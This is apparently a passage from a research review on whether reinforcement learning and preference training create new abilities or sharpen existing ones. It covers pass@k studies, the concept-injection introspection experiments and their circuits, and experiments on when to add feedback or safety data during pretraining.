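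*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* perhaps has the best design for settling the question, because the researchers know everything in the pretraining data. They pretrained a transformer on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. It learned to solve new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Training only on the model's own correct answers, similar to the STaR method in the parity experiments, helped early on but then levelled off. "Rarely" leaves open the possibility that the pretrained model could already produce the solutions, and a toy grammar is very different from mathematics, but this is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning adds solutions than a failure within 128 attempts.

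### Search agents that do in one attempt what once took eight

Yue and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might do more for agents, which act over many steps and get new information as they go. *KARL* (2026) provides a test. In it, the software company Databricks trained GLM 4.5 Air, an existing open model, to answer questions by repeatedly searching a collection of documents. One version learned to write reports on biomedical questions, and a grader scored each report by how many of the expected facts it contained.

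Those scores are not simply right or wrong, so Databricks used max@k, the average best score in k attempts. After three rounds of training, the model scored as well in a single attempt as the original model did in its best of eight. Its best of two exceeded the original's best of 16. Training raised max@k at every k Databricks measured, as would be expected if it had added solutions.

A second version learned to identify a person or thing from several clues. Databricks gave the original model 16 attempts at each question and trained only on the questions it got right some of the time. Of the questions the original model failed all 16 times, the trained model answered 37.2% correctly at least once. Databricks presents this as direct evidence that the model gained new capabilities.

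That figure is less convincing than the max@k curve, because 16 attempts are too few to show that a question is out of reach. If the original model had a 3% chance of answering each of these questions correctly, it would have about a 39% chance of getting any given one right at least once in another 16 attempts, without any training. Databricks would need to test the original model a second time to rule this out. But luck can't explain the whole change. After training, the model always gave correct answers to a third of the questions it had previously got right some of the time, while only 6.4% of those it had always got right became ones it got right some of the time.

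Another experiment helps show where the improvement lies. During a long search, the agent has to shorten its record of what it has found. Databricks had one model search and another shorten the record, and measured the share of questions the pair answered correctly.

| Model that searches | Original model shortens the record | Trained model shortens the record |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.44 | 0.54 |
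| Trained | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Replacing only the model that shortens the record raised the score by 10 points, compared with two points for replacing only the model that searches, so most of the gain came from better decisions about what to keep. This fits Wang and colleagues' account, since making one step more reliable can make a long task achievable. But GLM 4.5 Air was already a working agent before this training, so the comparison does not show what reinforcement learning adds to a model trained only by next-token prediction.

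### Two properties of the starting model

Qu tries to explain why these experiments disagree by proposing that what reinforcement learning can do depends on two properties of the starting model. Full-solution support is how often the model already produces a complete correct solution within a practical number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how well it performs each component step when given the correct intermediate result and told what to do next.

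Qu would estimate support by pass@K, where K is the largest affordable number of attempts. Coverage is the success rate on the weakest step, so a model that does three steps with success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20 has a coverage of 0.20. To find out whether connecting the steps is the problem, researchers can also give the model the first t steps of a correct solution. If H(t) is its chance of finishing from there, then

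G(t) = H(t) − H(0)

is the benefit of the head start. A large gap suggests that the model can carry out the remaining steps but has trouble reaching them unaided.

The two measurements define three regimes:

- Amplification: support and coverage are both high. Reinforcement learning should mainly make existing solutions more frequent, as in the experiments of Yue and colleagues.
- Composition-limited: the model can do the steps but rarely or never completes a whole solution. Reinforcement learning can expand its reach if it sometimes succeeds in training. If it never does, it needs worked examples of combined steps, easier problems first or rewards for partial solutions.
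- Acquisition-limited: the model also lacks at least some of the steps. It probably needs more pretraining or supervised examples before reinforcement learning can help.

A model might also solve whole problems while failing at the steps they supposedly require. Qu takes this as a sign of faulty measurement, because the model may have memorised the answer or used a different method.

The operations in the digit-string experiment from the first section included moving the first digit to the end (F) and adding three to the first digit (G). Qu also varied the supervised training that came before reinforcement learning. The table gives results for one of the three models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on sequences of two to four operations. A model received a reward only if it got every step right.

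| Supervised training | Accuracy on F alone / G alone | pass@1 before and after RL | pass@64 before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 100% / 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 mixed sequences | 100% / 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed sequences | 95% / 1% | 0.5% → 39.9% | 9.3% → 55.1% |
| F and G | 100% / 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 100% / 100% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
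| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 100% / 100% | 19.2% → 86.8% | 53.3% → 97.1% |

The model that performed both operations perfectly but had not been trained on mixed sequences learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because it produced no correct solutions to reward. The formula p^M predicts near-perfect success for this model, so connecting the steps was clearly the whole difficulty. Supervised training on single operations may even have trained the model to stop after one. Training on a hundred mixed sequences was enough to produce occasional successes, and reinforcement learning then raised success on the first attempt and within 64 attempts.

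Gemma-3-1B, the exception described in the first section, fits the same explanation. Its six early successes came in 128,000 attempts on the training problems, a rate of about one in 21,000. At that rate, the 9,600 attempts on the test problems would all fail about 64% of the time, so the model could initially score zero on the test despite having a small chance of success.

The evidence for primitive coverage is weaker. After training on F and 300 mixed sequences, the Qwen model could hardly perform G when prompted for it alone, yet it used G correctly in some complete solutions. It then gained more from reinforcement learning than the version that had mastered both operations but had been trained on only 100 mixed sequences. Whether a model "has" a component skill evidently depends on the prompt. Qu accepts that the experiments do not show that coverage predicts anything that support does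 not already predict.

Coverage may still matter earlier in training. With 100 mixed sequences, all three models that had learned both operations could sometimes solve whole problems, while none of those that had learned only F could. Knowing the steps may therefore reduce the number of combined examples a model needs. This result comes from small models and an artificial task with only two operations. A real mathematics problem has many possible solutions, and people can divide each into steps in different ways.

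### The free-energy account

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, approach the same question through an idea from physics. A physical system tends towards states with low free energy, which balances low energy against high entropy (roughly, how spread out the system is over its possible states). In their version, good answers have low energy, and departures from the base model's probabilities take the place of lost entropy. Training minimises

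F(q) = E_q[ E(x, y) ] + β · KL(q ‖ p₀)

where p₀ is the base model, q is the model after training, E_q is an average over its answers and E(x, y) is the energy of answer y to prompt x. If the energy is the reward with its sign reversed, this is the RLHF objective with its sign reversed. Its solution is the same reweighted model as before.

Supervised fine-tuning fits the same formula. If p_demo is the distribution of the example answers, the energy that makes it the optimum is

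E_SFT(x, y) = −β log( p_demo(y | x) / p₀(y | x) )

If an answer makes up half of the examples for a prompt but the base model gives it once in a million attempts, its energy with β = 1 is −13.1, which strongly favours that answer. As the base model's probability approaches zero, the energy falls without limit and the formula breaks down. Li and Liu place the boundary between bringing out a capability and creating one at this limit.

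Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so Li and Liu replace this strict boundary with accessible support, the set of behaviours that a model can produce within practical limits on sampling and training. They distinguish four cases. In the first, the model already behaves as wanted most of the time. In the second, it does so rarely, but often enough for repeated sampling to find the behaviour. In the third, the behaviour requires a long series of unlikely steps that the model cannot complete without search, tools or feedback along the way. In the fourth, the behaviour is out of reach altogether, and training needs new information.

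In both accounts, the answer depends on the starting model and the number of attempts available, but the two can classify the same result differently. Qu, for example, treats Gemma's improvement at chaining operations as evidence of learning to combine skills, because complete solutions were extremely rare before training and common afterwards. By Li and Liu's definition, the improvement looks more like reweighting, because repeated sampling had already produced a few successes and the training added no search or tools. Li and Liu also insist that beating ordinary SFT is not enough to give reinforcement learning special credit, and that the fair comparison is with SFT on answers that a checker has selected.

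That demand is reasonable, and some experiments nearly meet it. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, training on selected correct answers stopped improving the model, while reinforcement learning continued to improve it. Li and Liu offer no experiments of their own and no way to measure accessible support, so Qu's proposal is easier to test.

The free-energy formula also treats each prompt separately, so rewards for answers to one prompt do not affect its predictions for another. Wang and colleagues rewarded only single-step answers, yet their models improved on problems with up to five steps. The formula does not predict this improvement, which happened because the same parameters produce both kinds of answer. The strongest evidence for expansion therefore comes from generalisation between problems.

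### What remains in dispute

Hardly anyone disputes that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more reliable, or that a model learns nothing from a reward for complete solutions if none of its attempts succeeds. The remaining disagreement is partly about terms. If a model's success rate on a problem rises from one in 20,000 to one in two, some researchers call this a new capability and others call it sharpening. More sampling can narrow the disagreement but not settle it, because after n attempts without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts per problem.

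Other disagreements are about facts. Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine functions, while the models in *Select and Improve* needed examples of combination first. Researchers could test the proposed explanation by running both tasks on the same models and counting how often each model completes a combination before any reinforcement learning. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) is a step toward this test. It reuses the 24 string functions from Yuan and colleagues, adds ten ways of passing results between them, and varies whether supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning use single skills or combinations.

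It is also unclear how much of this applies to real mathematics and programming. The clearest evidence for expansion comes from invented strings, grammars and number systems, where researchers know the component skills. On ordinary mathematics, Yue and colleagues found little or no expansion, but their controlled run was short and used only 2,000 training problems. In *OMEGA*, models trained with reinforcement learning still scored near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of strategy. A convincing test would start from a base model with public pretraining data, train it for much longer on varied problems, and compare thousands of attempts per problem before and after.

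## Noticing an injected concept: an ability that appears with preference training

A base model can solve most mathematics problems at least occasionally, so the dispute there is about how often. In another kind of test, researchers alter a model's internal activity and ask whether it notices anything. The two base models they have tried did no better than chance. After preference training on ordinary prompts that never mention such alterations, both beat chance, one only slightly.

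### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced the experiment with Anthropic's Claude models. While a model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. To get a vector for a concept such as bread, researchers record these numbers at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for many other words. They then add the vector while the model reads a different prompt:

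h′ = h + α · v

where h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is the concept vector and α is the strength. The prompt explains that a researcher injects a "thought" on half of the trials, and asks whether the model detects one and what it is about. The text is the same with and without an injection, so only the altered activity can help the model tell the two apart.

In one trial, Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters into Claude Opus 4.1. The model reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting, and did so before its own output could have revealed the concept. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. Lindsey calls this introspective awareness, but stresses that it is unreliable and may differ greatly from human introspection.

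The detection rate is the share of injected trials on which the model reports an injection. The false-positive rate is the share of untouched trials on which it does. A model that always says yes detects every injection, so the detection rate means nothing alone. If half of the trials contain an injection, then

accuracy = ½ + ½ · (detection rate − false-positive rate)

and only the difference counts. A difference of 14 points means 57% correct answers, where guessing gives 50%.

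### Where in training the ability appears

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, ran the experiment on open models at different stages of training. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one. The instruct version, which has had all of Google's post-training, reported one on about 38% of trials with an injection and none of the trials without one. The improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms.

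OLMo 3.1 32B has public versions from after each training stage. The base and SFT versions gave many false alarms and could not distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. The DPO version was the first with almost no false alarms and a moderate detection rate. The detection rate minus the false alarm rate was −11.5 points after SFT and +9.8 after DPO, so the SFT version reported injections more often when there were none. Scoring may contribute to this negative difference, because the language model that judged the answers counted garbled ones as "no", and injections garble some answers.

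To find out what DPO contributes, Macar and colleagues trained the model in different ways on 5,000 preference pairs from OLMo's public data. They started from the SFT version except where the table shows a different starting point.

| Training | Detection rate minus false-positive rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| A different contrastive loss, with a KL penalty | +14.3 |
| DPO without the reference model | +12.8 |
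| DPO applied straight to the base model | +8.4 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled at random | +0.6 |
| SFT on the preferred responses | −13.5 |
| SFT on the preferred responses, with a KL penalty | −15.6 |
| SFT on the rejected responses | −16.2 |
| DPO with every preference reversed | −21.8 |

SFT on the preferred responses alone did not produce the ability. Adding a KL penalty to SFT did not help, and removing the reference model from DPO did little harm, so the benefit does not come from staying close to the starting model. Shuffling the preference labels removed their information but kept the same responses and loss as standard DPO, and the gain disappeared. Reversing the labels made the model worse than any other treatment did. A different contrastive loss also worked, so the effect is not specific to DPO's formula. The effect also appeared in the run on the base model, so SFT is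 not a necessary first step.

The subject of the pairs mattered much less. Training only on multilingual pairs gave a gain of 14.9 points, compared with 8.3 for code and 7.8 for mathematics. Training only on safety pairs, where one might expect models to deny having thoughts, gave the smallest gain, 3.8 points.

The gradients show how the two losses differ. For each pair, DPO moves the parameters in the direction

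∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)

while SFT on the preferred response uses only the first term. Whatever the two responses share, such as their topic and fluent English, largely cancels in DPO, which leaves what makes one better than the other. This doesn't explain why learning that difference should help a model notice an injection, and Macar and colleagues say they did not find the reason.

### What the comparison leaves open

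These results suggest that the ability comes from the contrast between responses, but they don't show that next-token prediction can't produce it. The SFT runs had no information about which of two responses people preferred. A fairer test would include that information, for example by writing a score in front of each answer, as Hu and colleagues did. The SFT runs also used DPO's learning rate, which may not suit them. DPO is sensitive to its settings too, since raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 removed the gain.

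The effect was also small in Gemma. The best DPO run on its base model reached +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for Google's instruct model, so most of the instruct model's ability must come from other data or other stages of post-training.

Models can learn this ability more directly from examples of the task. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model to report injections, and it did almost as well on concepts absent from its training. According to Macar and colleagues, the best model from this work detected 95.5% of injections of new concepts with no false positives. A contrastive loss therefore seems unnecessary when the training examples show what to report. DPO is unusual because it produced some of the ability from data that did not involve this task.

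### A detector or a confident "no"?

Preference training might teach something simpler than detection. The forum post *Introspection or entropy* asked 14 open models whether they detected an injected concept, and also asked them factual questions with obvious answers, such as whether the Earth is flat. It measured the log-odds of "yes", which are zero when yes and no are equally likely. Injection tended to move the log-odds towards zero from either side, making the model less sure of its usual answer. On average, injection moved answers to the detection question no further towards "yes" than answers to the factual ones, though individual models differed widely in both directions.

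A made-up example shows how this could imitate detection. Suppose an injection divides the log-odds by four.

| Model's usual answer | Log-odds of "yes", before → after injection | Chance of "yes", before → after injection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm no | −6 → −1.5 | 0.2% → 18% | +18 points |
| Undecided | −0.3 → −0.08 | 43% → 48% | +5 points |
| Leaning to yes | +1 → +0.25 | 73% → 56% | −17 points |

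None of these models has a detector, but the first seems to notice injections. OLMo's scores are similar, with detections exceeding false alarms once DPO has almost eliminated the false alarms. Gemma's improvement also came entirely from answering "no" more reliably on trials without an injection. On this account, preference training teaches a model to answer "no" reliably, and an injection then disrupts that answer.

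Other evidence suggests this can't be the whole explanation. Growing uncertainty can't push the chance of "yes" above one half, yet Gemma's instruct version reported the injection at least 90% of the time for 55 of 500 concepts. The successful vectors also don't all point towards "yes". Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily detected concepts and steered the model from one towards the other, then in reverse. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions led the model to report an injection, which a single "yes" direction could not produce.

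The best evidence comes from asking models where a concept was injected, because a general shift towards answering "yes" can't identify the position. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in the prompt and asked for the position, or "none" if nothing had been injected. Three instruct models from different families chose the right position in 44% to 66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for random guessing. On untouched trials, they correctly answered "none" 63% to 89% of the time. However, Zou and colleagues chose concepts that had been easy to locate in earlier trials.

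So at least some instruct models detect injections. But the evidence that DPO creates this ability comes mainly from OLMo, where the gains of 10 to 14 points are small enough that the firm "no" could explain them. Running Zou and colleagues' location task on OLMo's SFT and DPO versions would help settle this, because a model that had learned only to say "no" still couldn't name the right position.

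### What the models notice

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two much larger open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported 54% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B reported 32%. Neither model gave a false alarm in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). The models often named the wrong concept, and "apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can tell that something is unusual without knowing what it is, and then guess a common, concrete word.

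Lederman and Mahowald's controls show that an injection can easily produce false claims too. At many layers, the models answered yes about as often when asked whether some other model had received an injection as when asked about themselves. Even at one of the better layers, an injection led Qwen to claim in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than that, so they think the effect is real, but part of the raw detection rate probably comes from a tendency to agree with strange suggestions.

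Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the reports concern internal states. They added a third kind of trial, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often called this an injected thought. Even when offered "manipulated text" as a separate answer, neither these models nor Gemma 3 27B, the model Macar and colleagues studied most closely, could reliably tell manipulated text from an injected thought. Singh and colleagues think the models are sensitive to anything irregular, whether it comes from the text or from an intervention.

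Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an internal change still counts as introspection if the report depends on the change and isn't a direct translation of it into words. The base models did not show this ability to notice an irregularity in their own processing, whether or not it counts as introspection. The ability is narrower than "introspective awareness" suggests, and these experiments don't show that a model could report its ordinary reasoning accurately.

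Some models don't show even this much. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activity of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters while they worked on standard benchmark questions. The models' reports separated altered from unaltered runs with a score of 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that a general shift towards answering "yes" explained the whole apparent effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Small size can't be the only reason for such failures, because the smallest model Zou and colleagues tested had four billion parameters. The concepts chosen, the strength of the injection and the question asked evidently matter too.

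Models can fail at this task even when their activations contain the relevant information. A probe applied to the activations of two of Ferrara's models recognised altered runs with 75% accuracy in one and 95.8% in the other, but the models did not use this information in their answers.

### The circuit behind the reports

Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma's instruct version turns this evidence into an answer. They used transcoders, which are networks trained separately to reproduce what a model's MLP layers do using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the circuit they describe, hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers", mostly in the layers just after the injection, respond more strongly the further the activity moves in a particular direction. A much smaller group of "gate" features in later layers promotes the answer "no" and is most active when there is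 no injection. When the evidence carriers suppress these gates, the gates stop promoting "no" and the model can report an injection.

To test this, they injected a concept but reset up to 200 gate features to their values without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection made the model falsely report one in up to 25.1% of trials. Resetting 441,000 evidence carriers cut detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, but no small subset had much effect.

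Zou and colleagues studied attention heads directly instead of through transcoders and found a similar division among them. A group of 32 heads affects whether the model reports a change, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position. Macar and colleagues had found no single head that mattered, but the two results are compatible because Zou and colleagues changed all 32 heads together.

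Macar and colleagues report that the two-stage circuit is absent from the base model. If so, it would be a new mechanism, unlike the circuits for grammar, which instruction tuning seems to leave largely in place. However, the evidence that the base model lacks the circuit is weaker than the evidence that the instruct model has it. The main gate's typical response was much weaker in the base model but not missing. The transcoders had been trained on the instruct model, so they may describe the base model's features poorly. Replacing the output of individual layers in the base model had no meaningful effect, but this was expected because the base model answers much the same with or without an injection, so there was no detection to disrupt.

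The gate features also respond to ordinary text. The main one responds to text leading up to an emphatic "no", as in "she could hardly say no". A base model also has to predict such text, so post-training may have connected existing features in a new way instead of building the circuit from nothing.

### How much of the ability lies unused

At half the usual injection strength, Gemma's instruct version detected only 10.8% of injections, with no false positives. Macar and colleagues then removed its refusal direction, which is the average difference between its activity on harmful and harmless requests. The detection rate rose to 63.8%, and the false positive rate rose to 7.3%. The researchers suspect that training models to refuse requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts. If so, post-training both produced the ability and suppressed much of it.

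Lindsey found something similar in Claude. Some older models tended to refuse the exercises, and versions trained to avoid refusals did better on them.

Macar and colleagues got a larger effect from an even smaller change, a single trained vector added to one layer's output on every trial. They trained it on 8,000 examples of correct answers with and without injections. On 100 concepts held back from training, it raised detection by 74.7 points without adding false positives. The vector has 5,376 numbers, which take up about 11 kilobytes at 16 bits each. By the program-length measure that Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed, the instruct model needed very little extra information to do the task well.

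Prompts can also bring out the ability. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation. They removed the injection before asking the model whether there had been one, so it could use only the traces left in its stored activity. The model's probability of saying yes was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, these figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%.

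Asking the vaguer question of whether some concept seemed particularly salient gave up to 84% accuracy, with the best result when meaningless filler text replaced the document. But a model might answer that question from the concept's ordinary influence, without noticing that anyone had interfered. The document's effect also varies between models. It lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%.

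Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also converted the activity at each layer of Qwen into a prediction of the next word. After an injection, "yes" became very likely in the late layers and then much less likely in the last two or three. They suggest that this suppression might come from post-training, or from pretraining on ordinary text, which rarely describes language models with such abilities. They say the most direct test is to compare base and instruct models using their procedure.

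### Whether better prompts would reveal it in base models

Macar and colleagues gave the base models a plain-text version of the dialogue they used with the instruct models. A base model is unlikely to treat this as a sincere question, since it is continuing a transcript about a scientist injecting thoughts into an AI. In many plausible continuations, the AI says it notices an injected thought. This could explain the 42% false-positive rate even if the model had some usable evidence of the injection. A reader of *Latent introspection and other open source introspection*, a post by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, suggested that base models might develop the ability but suppress it because it does not help them predict text.

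Researchers could test the base model more fairly by putting several completed trials into the prompt, injecting a concept during some of them, and writing the correct answer after each. If the model then answered a new trial correctly, it would have had the ability all along. They could also train a single vector on the base model, as Macar and colleagues did on the instruct model. If an 11-kilobyte vector were also enough for the base model to notice injected concepts, the case for a new ability would be much weaker.

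With the prompt that Macar and colleagues used, the base model fails the test of reach as well as reliability. More sampling helps only if a model says yes at different rates with and without an injection. A model that says yes to 10.8% of injections and never otherwise would catch an injection at least once in 20 attempts about 90% of the time, provided the rate is the same for every concept. The base model says yes about 40% of the time whether or not a concept was injected, so it gains nothing from repetition. Most base models do not fail this completely on mathematics.

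The small amount of training needed is the strongest reason to think the base model already had most of the mechanism for detecting an injected concept. One pass through 5,000 preference pairs, or 625 updates, took the OLMo base model to a difference of +8.4 points. The pairs came from a general dataset of coding, mathematics, translation and similar tasks. Training on them could have taught the model when to say "no", or to use evidence it already had when answering, but it is unlikely to have created a detector from scratch.

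## Mixing the objectives from the start of training

In the injection experiments, preference training worked both on a base model and on one that had already undergone SFT. Order and timing may matter more for other abilities. Developers usually finish next-token prediction on general text before they introduce any feedback, but a model might learn something different from the same signals if it received them together or in another order.

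### Labelling text during pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. In place of people's preferences, they used three automatic scorers: a classifier of toxic comments, a detector of personal information such as names and email addresses, and a tool that checked Python code against a style guide. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens.

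Conditional training worked best overall of the five methods tried for using the scores. A program scores each sentence or line of code and puts a marker in front of it, "good" if the score is above a threshold and "bad" if not. The model trains on both the markers and the text, using the ordinary next-token loss. To get good text from the trained model, a user starts it with the "good" marker.

Bayes' rule shows what this should achieve. For a single sentence x,

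P(x | good) = P(x) · P(good | x) / P(good)

The scorer always gives a sentence the same label, so P(good | x) is either 1 or 0. An ideal model would therefore write good sentences in the same proportions as an ordinary model and never write bad ones. If 2% of sentences were bad, each good one would become about 1.02 times as likely. This reweights sentences, as RLHF does, but without a second loss. Deleting low-scoring documents is meant to achieve much the same result, but the model then learns nothing from them. On two of the three tasks, deletion moved the models furthest from GPT-3's predictions; closeness to those predictions served as a rough measure of general ability.

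Conditional training cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Korbak and colleagues compared it with the usual order by taking ordinary models that were half or nine tenths of the way through pretraining and using feedback only for the remainder. The model trained with feedback throughout produced 1.3 pieces of personal information per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.8 when feedback covered the second half of training and 2.3 when it covered only the last tenth. Another model then searched for prompts that would draw out personal information. It needed ten rounds to get as much from the model trained with feedback throughout as it got from a fine-tuned model in one round.

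Models given conditional training mostly matched ordinarily pretrained models in general ability. They were slightly better at predicting the last word of a passage and nearly as good on a set of language-understanding tasks. They were worse at writing working programs, and their text was somewhat less varied.

These results don't isolate timing, because the models with later feedback also got less of it. All three models trained on the same number of tokens, but the scorers labelled 3.3 billion of them for one model, 1.7 billion for another and 0.3 billion for the third. The new markers also disrupted the fine-tuned models for about 100 million tokens, a third of the shorter fine-tuning run. The fine-tuning was supervised. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it did worse, so they did not compare conditional training with a successful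 RLHF run.

### The same text, early or late

A later experiment holds the amount of feedback fixed. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, had a language model write short first-person comments on about a tenth of the pretraining documents, judging each document's content by a written list of values. One model's training data included these comments throughout pretraining, and another's included them only in the final phase. The loss covered exactly the same tokens for both models, and both then went through the same supervised fine-tuning.

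The model with early comments followed the written values more closely and chose the harmful option less often in moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training. Its advantage on the dilemmas grew from about 4 points for models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens to 19 points for models with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. Late comments worked at least as well for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). The advantage of early comments also depended on fine-tuning examples written in the same voice as the comments. Every stage used next-token prediction, so the order of training can matter a good deal without a second objective.

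Starting earlier isn't always better, though. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, started adding safety material after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. The material included rewritten harmful documents, examples of refusals and a tag for harmful text, similar to the "bad" marker. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% produced the safest models. With a search that used the tag to avoid harmful continuations, starting at 0% was best. An earlier start again meant more safety data, but it did not visibly reduce capability. Models averaged 37.2% on standard benchmarks with safety material from the start and 36.1% with none. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports that adding synthetic alignment text to pretraining had only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

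### Reinforcement learning on unfinished models

These studies concern a model's values and habits. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) varied the timing and order of reinforcement learning for mathematics. The researchers pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy with SFT on worked solutions, reinforcement learning with a program that checked the final answer, or SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

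Reinforcement learning applied after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining raised first-attempt success on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone, without worked solutions, did about as well on the first attempt as SFT followed by reinforcement learning. With less pretraining, some runs failed only because of their random seed.

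*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) suggests why reinforcement learning is risky early in training. Wang and colleagues' formula implies that a model rarely completes a whole solution and earns a reward if it often gets single steps wrong. A model trained with reinforcement learning therefore stalls at first and then improves quickly, while one trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) learns from every step of every example from the beginning.

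SFT raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Reinforcement learning after SFT raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32, while reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained model raised both. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this is because SFT shows the model worked solutions to the same questions that reinforcement learning then uses, so reinforcement learning mostly refines solutions the model has already seen. Without SFT, the model has to find its own solutions. On this view, the sharpening that other researchers attribute to reinforcement learning is a result of the SFT before it.

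There are reasons to doubt this. From 10 billion tokens onwards, the two routes ended at about the same pass@32. One counts as expansion and the other as sharpening largely because, in the second, SFT had already supplied most of the gain before reinforcement learning began. Yue and colleagues also found sharpening in Qwen base models that had no separate SFT stage. The pretraining data for those models may have included many worked solutions, which would fit the hypothesis, but then exposure would have to be measured in that data too. A direct test would use one set of questions for SFT and a different set for reinforcement learning. If pass@32 still fell, SFT on solutions to the reinforcement learning questions couldn't be the cause. Pass@32 is also a weak test of which problems a model can solve at all, because it can rise when the model more often produces solutions that it already produced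 once in a few hundred attempts.

The results also depended on the training text. When SFT used all the worked solutions in the dataset, about 23 per problem, SFT alone had a higher pass@32 than either direct reinforcement learning or SFT followed by reinforcement learning. So next-token prediction on varied solutions did more than the reward to increase the share of problems the model could solve within 32 attempts. On harder competition problems, direct reinforcement learning stayed behind the usual sequence of SFT and then reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics to pretraining narrowed the gap, but using a model four times as large did not.

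Bansal and colleagues then combined the two kinds of training. At each step, they computed one update from worked solutions and another from the reward, both starting from the same weights θ, and applied the average:

θ_new = θ + ½ · (Δ_SFT + Δ_RL)

This combination resembles PPO-ptx, with worked solutions in place of web text. It gave the highest pass@32 of all the recipes with one worked solution per problem, at every stage of pretraining tested. It also preserved the model's scores on tests outside mathematics, which SFT lowered by 4 to 8 points. But its pass@1 was lower than that of SFT or reinforcement learning alone, so it widened coverage but made the model less reliable on a single attempt.

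None of these comparisons used equal compute. Each method ran until it stopped improving, which took a few hours for SFT and several days for reinforcement learning. The paper also cites a warning by Limozin and colleagues (2026) that several earlier mixed methods had looked good only against weak SFT baselines, and that a correct two-stage pipeline could match or beat the mixed methods.

Even if reinforcement learning works after 4 billion tokens, it may not be the best use of computing power at that point. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that more pretraining data makes reward rise faster during later reinforcement learning. When the total computing budget is small, pretraining contributes most of the final performance, and the best share for reinforcement learning grows with the budget. The paper estimates that share from fitted formulas, not by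 training a model at every budget.

### Rewards for predicting text

Some methods attach a reward to next-token prediction instead of alternating between two kinds of data. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model reads part of a text, writes its reasoning and predicts what comes next. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the actual continuation and 0 otherwise, so any text can serve as a reinforcement learning problem.

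This objective differs from the usual loss, even though both concern the next token. Suppose a context is followed by "steps" 60% of the time and "examples" 40% of the time. The usual loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The average reward is highest when the model always answers "steps". It is then 0.6, compared with 0.52 if the model samples from those probabilities.

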